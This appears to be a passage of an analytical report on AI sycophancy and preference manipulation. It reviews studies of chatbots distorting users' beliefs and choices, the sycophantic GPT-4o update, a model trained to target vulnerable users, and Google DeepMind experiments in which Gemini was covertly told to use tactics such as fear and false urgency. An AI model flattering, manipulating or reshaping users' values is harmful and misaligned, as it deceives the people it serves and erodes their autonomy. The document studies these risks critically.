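These rates are low, though at 100 million conversations a day even 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Users asked exactly what to write to a partner and when to send it, and some came back upset, with one summary of such cases including the phrase "it wasn't me".

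The figures depend on an AI model's ratings of how serious each case was. These were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

Value judgements matter most for preference manipulation, and the study detected no case in which they had actually been distorted. This is only weakly reassuring, because the method could detect distortion only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person who regrets a text message may come back and complain, but someone who has gradually adopted a chatbot's idea of what a good marriage requires would see nothing to complain about. Even among users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, most still held them when the conversation ended.

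Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer, sometimes favoured answers with this potential too, although its makers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. These findings match OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o and the ratings in the experiments on quarrels. The researchers point out that they may also show that people often want to defer to someone else, which needn't be bad for them, since patients, for example, defer to doctors for good reasons.

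Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with such potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, users may have grown more trusting, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Changed preferences and unsteady ones

There is good evidence that training chatbots on user approval encourages sycophancy. It is much less clear whether sycophantic chatbots have a lasting effect on what people want. Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of a single conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users across conversations. The 2026 experiment on chatbots and moral judgements is better evidence of a lasting effect, but it followed people for only two weeks.

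*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) is partly a review of research on how long-term AI use affects people. One study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. That loss is a lasting effect of AI, but it isn't necessarily a change in preferences, since a doctor can lose a skill and still want to have it.

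Even a study that followed people for years could easily mistake ordinary inconsistency for influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as their number of dependent children, their past drinking and the years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

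Participants changed their answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, even though nobody was trying to influence them. They were least consistent on the hardest choices, and their patterns of judgement differed more when more time had passed between sessions.

Some of these people may have been working out what they believed. Over the sessions, many came to rely more on the one or two facts they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues note that this could reflect a more settled moral view, or just tiredness. A record of choices doesn't show which, but an AI system trained on those choices should probably follow the change only if it came from further thought.

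The result also complicates any attempt to protect people's initial preferences. If someone would have answered one question in six differently on another day, a system that learns from a single session will treat some temporary answers as that person's values. Software trained on the early answers of the least consistent participants generally became worse at predicting their later answers.

Suppose a company surveys its users, gives them a new assistant for six months, and finds that 15 per cent of their answers to moral questions have changed. This alone would not show that the assistant caused the changes, because a similar share might have changed without it. The company would need a comparison group that used a different assistant or none, and it would need to ask everyone each question more than once to estimate how much their answers vary anyway. It should also check whether the changes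 tend in one direction, because random inconsistency should mostly cancel out across thousands of people, whereas an assistant that is changing its users' values may move many of them the same way.

Even this design could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant greatly changed the values of 2 per cent of its users and left the rest alone, the average would hardly change. Those few users might also change in different directions if the assistant pushed each toward whatever already tempted them. To detect this, a company would have to follow the same individuals over time and examine those who changed most, which means keeping detailed records of the private values of its most vulnerable users.

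## Manipulation in AI companies' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. This policy partly determines whether the company would ever run such a study. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both included manipulation in their frameworks, although OpenAI left it out for about a year. Both companies focus mainly on malicious people who use a model to influence others.

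### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, in 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests new models against them, and promises not to release a model that reaches a threshold until safeguards have made the risk small enough.

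A risk must now meet five criteria to be tracked, and a slow change in what users want would fit most of them poorly.

| Test | What OpenAI requires | Slow preference change |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Hard to trace |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for harm | Would have to follow users for months |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably fails |
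| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 | Feeds may already have caused it by then |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Not instantaneous, but perhaps irremediable |

To explain why it dropped persuasion, OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm and said only that persuasion does not fit the criteria. In 2020, Kokotajlo had described how persuasion could lead to catastrophe by worsening public reasoning, which would make an AI takeover harder to prevent. That path is indirect, and a test of a single model could hardly measure it.

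OpenAI also created a second list, for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm and need more research. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, but not persuasion. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, applying its rules for how models should behave, and investigating misuse such as influence operations. It also said it was still studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

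OpenAI therefore kept working on persuasion, but under the new framework no result of that work could block a model's release. The framework came out on 15 April 2025, and nine days later OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Keeping the persuasion category might not have prevented this, because a test of how well a model can change people's minds doesn't measure how readily it agrees with them.

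OpenAI defended its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, which is a sensible reason to keep the list short. The explanation is also a dated record of the company setting its own priorities, and it shows that the choice was deliberate. But the choice concerned persuasion, and OpenAI did not discuss gradual changes in what people want.

### What the EU code requires

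Three months later, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) included manipulation in a list of risks that OpenAI could not edit. The code sets out how companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, and that others may comply in their own way. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

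CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The final list mostly reflects the concerns of AI safety, and manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose description mentions fundamental rights.

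The Commission's definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large numbers of people or those who make important decisions. It mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but not preferences. The words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone planned the manipulation. But the code also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate people as a possible source of risk, so a company can't consider only malicious users.

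The English text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the detailed duties. For each of the four risks, a company must test its model before release, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model afterwards. It must also define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable, a company may use different criteria for other risks, but not for manipulation.

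### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new threshold, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Dragan already knew that AI could also shift people's preferences with no malicious person involved, because she had co-written the 2022 study in which simulated recommenders did so.

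Google DeepMind kept this approach in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026. The framework places manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. The company calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for CBRN threats and for misaligned models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

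The company recommends the same level of security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against stricter security partly on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Slower harm gives people more time to respond only if they notice it.

### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

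Google DeepMind has also done the most detailed work on how to test for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

In the health experiments, each participant chose a concern such as sleep and read about two invented food supplements. One worked quickly but was more likely to leave people groggy the next morning, and the other was slower but safer. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then turned over cards with reviews that favoured one supplement. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two.

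The researchers gave Gemini two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Participants then marked their preference again. They also chose whether to consult a health adviser and whether to give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement.

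The other experiments had the same design. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In public policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group. The table compares both versions of Gemini to the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
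| Existing view became stronger | More often with both versions | More often with both, especially the manipulative one | Less often with the goal-only version |
| View switched sides | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often with the manipulative version |
| Agreed to a petition or to see an adviser | More often with both versions | No difference detected | No difference detected |
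| Gave up or staked money | No difference detected | More often with both versions | No difference detected |

Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where its built-in safeguards may have made it less engaging in conversation. The cards in the health experiments were also unusually persuasive, which made them harder for Gemini to outperform.

In the public policy experiments, the only ones in which the researchers counted tactics, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. Yet people who talked to the manipulative version were no more likely to change their views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more.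 These correlations were exploratory, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. But they mean that a company can't judge a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases in its answers.

A change of view also does not show that manipulation caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because Gemini also used legitimate arguments, and some participants may have found these convincing. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to biased reading material, not the total effect of either. Results from one country were also a poor guide to results from another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

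The experiment took place in one session, so it shows whether a conversation changed a person's answer, but not whether the change lasted a week or what a year of such conversations would do. This limitation matters most for preference change. A follow-up would be difficult because the researchers explained the deception at the end and tested whether participants had understood, which probably weakened any effect. The supplements and funds were also new to everyone, so participants had no long-held preferences about them, though their opinions on public policy were closer to long-held preferences.

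Both versions of Gemini also had a hidden goal, so neither resembled an ordinary assistant that changes people only because of its training. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the experiments as simulated misuse and warns that they do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The company is considering how to test ethically whether a model can change deeply held personal beliefs. Such tests would bring the research closer to studying changes in people's values, but the model would still be instructed to persuade.

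### OpenAI lists manipulation again

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published policies with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The new framework applies alongside the older one. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Commission's definition also includes beliefs.

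The document sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks. A model reaches the second CBRN tier, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The document sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and includes only a short note that OpenAI's approach is exploratory because the field is so new. The company also says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

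The newness of the field can't fully explain why OpenAI has no tier for manipulation. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, but it still published them. It could have published a rough first tier for manipulation, as Google DeepMind did.

This appears to fall short of the code, which requires tiers and estimates for all four risks. But the public document is a summary. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, and OpenAI's may contain more. The companies and officials involved were also still working out how to assess manipulation well. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that in early 2026 a taskforce of signatories discussed how to define realistic scenarios for manipulation, for example through chatbots or widely shared AI-generated content.

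### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI has no tiers mainly because it doubts the value of testing models for manipulation before release. It believes that monitoring products after release and other system-wide measures may address many of these risks better. This makes sense for influence operations, because a propagandist needs accounts, an audience and a plan, which a company can detect in the use of its product but not by testing a model in a laboratory. The Google DeepMind study partly supports OpenAI's view, since its results varied so much between subjects and countries.

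An obvious objection to relying on monitoring is that it can find harm only after people have suffered it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a related case for tiers, arguing that a company that has to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable has less discretion when a finished model is waiting for release and commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. Akbulut and colleagues add that a company can reliably observe a model's behavior before release, and that trying to manipulate people wrongs them even if the attempt fails.

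The code requires both methods. At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The critics have the better argument on deliberate manipulation, because a company can run a study like Google DeepMind's before release and still watch for propagandists afterwards.

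OpenAI's argument is stronger for slow changes in preferences, which tests before release are unlikely to catch. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but a person's values may take years to shift. Monitoring would help only if it included checks for such shifts. The methods OpenAI describes include threat intelligence, automated detection and investigations, which are good ways to find people who break its rules. But a user whose preferences have slowly changed has broken no rule and may give the company only positive feedback.

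The code does suggest more suitable methods, such as surveys of how models affect people, vulnerable groups in particular, and support for independent research on those effects. It lists these as examples, so a company can comply without using them.

### What a misuse definition leaves out

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. Over two years, many users come to prefer talking to the agreeable chatbot and lose interest in friends who contradict them. This happens without anyone at the company planning it or any user doing anything wrong.

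Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation would not cover a model that changes a user's preferences in the course of normal use, because there is no threat actor. The part of its framework on misaligned models would not cover this either, because it concerns models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. The company's usual safeguards against misuse include suspending accounts, verifying users and blocking attempts to get round a model's restrictions, but none of these would help the affected user.

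OpenAI's newer framework does not fit this case any better. The chatbot ran no coordinated campaign. The framework's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but this case involved no incident.

The EU code comes closest to covering preference manipulation. Companies that sign it must look beyond the four named risks for other dangers to society, including to public mental health, and must consider whether the harm would be hard to reverse. But the code covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Williams and colleagues trained a small open model to target vulnerable users, so a company could argue that the danger comes from the training method rather than advanced capabilities. The cello player's video feed is even further outside the code, because a recommender is not a general-purpose model.

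Concentrating on misuse is defensible. These policies exist to prevent catastrophes, and it is easier to plan against an attacker with a clear aim than against a drift that nobody has yet measured. Both companies say they deal with less severe risks outside these policies, where there may be no published threshold and no commitment to delay a release.

Lack of expertise does not explain the gap well. Google DeepMind took its list of manipulative tactics from a 2024 paper. Its authors included Daniel Susser, who had defined online manipulation as a harm to autonomy; Matija Franklin, who had urged the EU to protect preferences as well as behaviour; and Tom Everitt, who had helped design a way to train systems without an incentive to change their users. People who had studied the slower problem in both ethics and safety thus contributed to a test that lasts one session.

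## Calls for a joint science of preference change

In 2022, Matija Franklin, who also helped write that list of tactics, and three co-authors called for a new field, Preference Science, devoted to the slower problem. They wanted psychologists, economists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers to work out together how AI changes what people want and which changes are acceptable.

Franklin and colleagues argued that if behaviour creates preferences, nudges may change what people want as well as what they do. A canteen that puts cake at eye level, for example, might give its customers a sweeter tooth. Designers of nudges often defend them by saying that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open, but that defence doesn't cover changes in preferences. In AI alignment, Russell had proposed machines whose purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and Franklin and colleagues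 called any such attempt futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. Russell had said much the same himself, so their complaint applies better to researchers who took up his proposal and ignored the warning.

### What counts as a preference

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but people choose badly when they are tired or misinformed. Researchers can also ask people what they prefer, but the answers depend on the wording of the question. Psychologists also measure how much someone likes a thing, and distinguish wanting one thing from preferring it to another. To cover all of this, Franklin and colleagues defined a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, which includes habits, emotions and goals.

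This definition has an advantage, because a study of choices alone would miss a growing craving in someone who keeps resisting it. But almost anything can qualify. The psychological framework they borrowed includes beliefs about consequences among the things that motivate people, so the definition includes some of the beliefs that the same article separates from preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin conceded that researchers use the word very vaguely and that much of the work on preference manipulation is also about beliefs. They left finer definitions for later.

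### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Someone may have racist instincts, for example, and wish they didn't. Many philosophers and economists hold that serving people's interests means giving them what they would want if they were well informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues answer that this standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their truest wants emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

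People also have preferences about how their preferences are formed. A man who wants to enjoy running (a meta-preference) may be glad that an app made him enjoy it, but resent that it did so with messages that shamed him in front of his friends. Franklin and colleagues suggest auditing services for such methods, much as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed auditing them for "sludge", meaning design that works against the user's interests.

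Their causal diagram connects preference and behaviour to capability, which covers a person's skills and knowledge, and to choice architecture, the surroundings in which people choose. Suppose a video app starts opening on short clips, and a film lover watches more of them. She gets out of practice at following a long film. People tend to prefer what they find easy, so she comes to like films less, and her clicks lead the app to offer fewer films.

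Franklin and colleagues support the individual links with psychological research, but the diagram doesn't show how strong any link is. Since it has nearly every factor influencing every other, hardly any result could contradict it. It is more useful as a checklist. If the film lover stops watching films, a researcher can use it to check whether she has lost interest, can no longer concentrate, or never sees films on offer.

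The article calls for experiments that treat preference as the main outcome, though it reports none itself. It suggests that company researchers could run them, since they have the data and can change a product quickly. It also calls for ethical and legal rules for such work, and for training engineers in the ethics of manipulation.

### Teaching a recommender what people want to want

Ashton and Franklin applied these ideas to recommender feeds. Carroll's and Farquhar's groups had developed methods that penalise shifts in users' preferences or remove the incentive to cause them. Ashton and Franklin thought these methods could not distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that a recommender would have to learn which preferences its users want to have. They also sorted preferences into four kinds.

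| | Glad to feel this way | Wishes to feel otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Likes something | Righteous pleasure | Guilty pleasure |
| Dislikes something | Righteous hatred | Guilty hatred |

One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that protected that author's existing tastes would never suggest a mushroom recipe.

Ashton and Franklin proposed that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about what they are about to see. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could tell it that this was a passing whim.

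A company could offer the second feature now. Asking permission is much harder because nobody can yet predict how one video will affect one person. A warning also suits a single shocking film better than a gradual change like the cello player's, since none of the thousands of videos that drew her away from the cello would have needed one.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that a recommender could first change its users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their apparent consent. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

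A company could avoid this by always using the meta-preferences a user first reported, but then it would still be applying a 16-year-old's answers when that user was 30. Choosing a baseline is therefore a problem for meta-preferences as well as preferences. Meta-preferences would still help if they do change more slowly, because people would have more time to notice that something was changing them.

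*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects that meta-preferences are not enough on their own, because deciding which of a person's wishes are well informed or free of pressure takes a view about good judgement that no ranking of preferences contains. The paper would have AI systems represent the reasons behind people's values, so that a system could distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling. It acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical. Franklin, a core contributor to the paper, had proposed meta-preferences as a remedy three years earlier.

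### What came of the call

The name Preference Science did not catch on. Franklin and Ashton published companion papers in workshop and conference proceedings, including their criticism of the draft AI Act. A doctoral grant from EPSRC, a British public funder of science and engineering, supported Ashton. Franklin and Ashton later joined Tan Zhi-Xuan and Micah Carroll, who had built simulated recommenders at Berkeley, to write *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* for a philosophy journal. The paper argues that preferences only stand in for people's values, norms and reasons, and so shouldn't be the target of alignment. It developed the theory further but did not provide the experiments called for in the 2022 article.

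*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which appeared in August 2026, describes such an experiment. Participants talked to an AI every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned personal topics to some and non-personal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything. At the start and end, all participants said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI.

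| Assigned topic | Preferred a human, day 1 | Preferred a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's initial preferences, the odds of preferring an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Because the researchers chose the topics, the difference is good evidence that behaviour can produce a preference.

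The result doesn't show manipulation, because some participants may have learned that an AI was better at such conversations than they had assumed. The figures also stop on day 28, so they don't show whether the preference lasted after the daily conversations ended. But the study recorded what people said they wanted before and after a month of use, which the large experiments on feeds mostly did not.

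### Three papers that found the gap again

Three papers from 2026 each say that research on alignment neglects how people change. Each gives the problem a new name or emphasis.

| Idea | The danger | The remedy | The support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive alignment | AI shapes people's preferences without limits | Constraints on how far it may do so | Review of psychology and a mathematical sketch |
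| Value lock-in | AI holds people to values that no longer suit them | Assistants that adapt faster | Simulations and proofs |
| Alignment myopia | AI pleases people now and harms them later | Training that takes account of long-term effects | Review of other studies |

Kanwal and Tran presented constructive alignment at a workshop in January. They credit Franklin and colleagues with the idea of meta-preferences, and turn it into five constraints on an AI system. It should not set a person's immediate wants against their deeper values, or make the factual errors behind their preferences worse. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. Alice would pass that last test, since she ended up happy with her fast food, so much depends on the remaining constraint, which limits influence directly:

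Δₜ = d( E[θₜ with the AI], E[θₜ on the baseline] ), and Σ Δₜ ≤ B

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the expected value, and d measures distance. The baseline is how the person would have developed otherwise, and B is the limit on total influence.

Suppose an assistant gives someone a lasting love of opera, which puts them 0.1 away from the baseline. The assistant uses 0.1 of its budget at every step, or 1.2 over twelve steps, so a lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one, even if the change is good. Because the formula compares averages, a feed that was equally likely to push a person far to the left or equally far to the right would leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and leave others to choose the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance.

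Franklin, by now at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues there wrote *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, people adapt to changing circumstances while AI assistants pull them back toward a record of their past values. In the simplest case, with one user and a steady rate of change, the person trails behind by

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person learns from circumstances. The paper's default values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Someone with no assistant is then 20 steps behind, and someone with an assistant is 40. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24.

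These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people. The assistant in the model can only slow changes in people's preferences. It has no clicks or ratings to gain by leading people to new preferences, so the model leaves out the incentive that worried Russell. The paper also acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish good social changes from harmful ones. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that slowed this change among its users would count as a failure in the model.

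Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, criticise companies for relying on people's immediate reactions to a chatbot's answers. They point out that recommender companies had already recognised this problem with clicks, but then mostly measured long-term value by whether users kept coming back. They want companies to consider AI's effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of identity when training it. They are concerned with well-being in general, including preferences, and warn that people may come to prefer company that never disagrees with them or asks anything of them.

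The remedies conflict. An assistant that quickly adopts its user's latest values avoids lock-in, but it will just as quickly adopt values it caused. Serving people's long-term well-being avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide what is good for them, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

Three papers in one year claimed there was a gap, but this is weak evidence that it exists, because researchers have a reason to call their own subject neglected. None of the three reports a new experiment on people, which is stronger evidence. Ignorance of earlier work doesn't explain the lack of experiments, since *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Krueger's, Carroll's and Franklin's papers as well as Kanwal and Tran's.

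### How separate the fields are

If safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, a problem that needs both could easily be neglected. Roytburg and Miller provide the best-known figures on this separation, but the figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

They compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics and searched more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. A language model then removed papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Their headline figure of 83.1 per cent is the share of these links that joined people on the same side.

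The labels are crude, since a technical paper that mentions both "human feedback", a safety term, and "transparency", an ethics term, is labelled mixed. This helps explain why about half the authors in the network, which included only people with at least two papers, were mixed.

The method also makes co-authors look alike, because the paper they share helps to determine both their labels. Under the stated rules, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, since that paper would have to match no keywords. Yet the results include links between the two sides, so the calculation apparently assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. The percentages fit this reading. Of safety authors' links, 73.5 per cent were within safety, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2 per cent were within ethics. For every 100 links within safety, this implies about 77 within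 ethics and 36 between the two. That puts 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, within a field, which matches the headline figure without a third group of authors. The headline figure therefore doesn't describe people who work exclusively in one field, although the paper says it does.

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison can't correct for that similarity. They stress that a few people connect the fields, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This finding is much less striking given that the figure is still 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels. A few very productive people would connect most of this network however one divided it.

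Safety and ethics researchers remain somewhat separate. Of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are even further from each other than from safety researchers.

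The study does not directly address preference manipulation. Neither of its keyword lists contains "preference" or "recommender", and because it excluded preprints, it did not cover the 2022 call for a Preference Science.

The people who studied preference change seem to have crossed between fields easily. *Full-Stack Alignment* has among its authors Franklin; Ivan Vendrov, who worked on the 2019 proposal on recommenders; Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had simulated user tampering; and David Duvenaud, who worked on the study of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Kanwal and Tran thank Russell. Separation between fields could still explain why this small group's work didn't spread further, but not why people who already knew each other's work produced so few experiments.

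### Distraction and vagueness

Roytburg and Miller suggest that each side's complaint about the other keeps the fields apart, though they didn't test this. The ethicists' complaint about speculative catastrophes is partly about justice, because present harms fall mainly on marginalised people, who are in effect told to wait. This argument is strong when the same money could have gone to either cause, but weaker when the donor would never have paid for something like an audit of biased hiring software.

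Engineers complain, sometimes rightly, that ethicists' demands are too vague, but fairness researchers have turned several such demands into measurements that engineers can use.

Preference manipulation can change someone's tastes slowly, with no obvious victim, so ethicists who put present injuries first have stronger cases to pursue. The principle "protect people's authentic preferences" is also at least as hard to build into a model as "be fair". Carroll's group showed that engineers can write a penalty for shifting preferences, but only after someone has chosen which version of the person's preferences to protect.

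### What funders ask for

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for technical work and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) cites the risk that AI systems might pursue goals of their own as the motive. The call covered 21 areas, and those marked as favourites include tests of whether a model could sabotage its developers and experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned.

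Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to these areas, left some room for preference manipulation. The first area it lists favours failures that arise when nobody is trying to cause them, which the companies' misuse definitions leave out. A chatbot that learned from ratings to pick out vulnerable users might well have qualified. But the same area requires a model to pursue an undesirable goal competently, and favours behaviour that its developers have clearly forbidden. A feed that slowly changes its users' tastes would have trouble meeting either criterion.

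*Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers manipulation under "human influence", one of six areas of risk, and includes influence that people can't perceive. The definition refers to AI "being used" to influence people, which suggests a user with a purpose. The institute gives priority to severe and widespread harm and to threats to national security.

The UK AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, the project had £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The institute describes alignment as making AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says many of the project's alignment questions concern scalable oversight,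 ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't easily check. An AI that changed what its supervisors wanted would defeat the purpose of oversight, so research on preference change could fit the programme, although following human intent doesn't by itself require anyone to ask where that intent came from.

### Separation, money and employers

When Wei Dai asked safety researchers in 2018 why they had said so little about AI corrupting human values, they mostly cited priorities and the difficulty of publishing. Their separation from ethicists is therefore a poor explanation for this neglect. It better explains why researchers keep reintroducing the same idea under new names.

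Lack of money is a more plausible reason for the shortage of experiments. Ashton had a doctoral grant, and the Amaranth Foundation supported Kanwal and Tran. That is enough for theory, but following thousands of people for a year costs far more. The large programmes mostly asked for other kinds of research, though this doesn't show that they turned such experiments down. The Alignment Project said it would consider projects outside its listed problems, and without knowing who applied to these programmes, nobody can say whether it was funders or researchers who lacked interest.

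Employers' interests are harder to judge. Google employed everyone who wrote the papers on value lock-in and alignment myopia, and both papers criticise how companies align their assistants, so Google evidently tolerates such criticism. But neither paper reports how Google's own users have changed, which outsiders can't easily find out. A company has a commercial reason not to publish such information. It may also not have it, since Denton and colleagues say that long studies are hard to scale up and their results are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour.

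Denton and colleagues also describe a separation between the people who measure how AI affects its users over time and the people who train the models. They say evidence of these effects usually comes after a model has been developed and rarely influences how companies train or test it. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions and shared benchmarks to bring ethics and safety researchers together. These might produce better studies, but OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it had not made that research part of the release decision.
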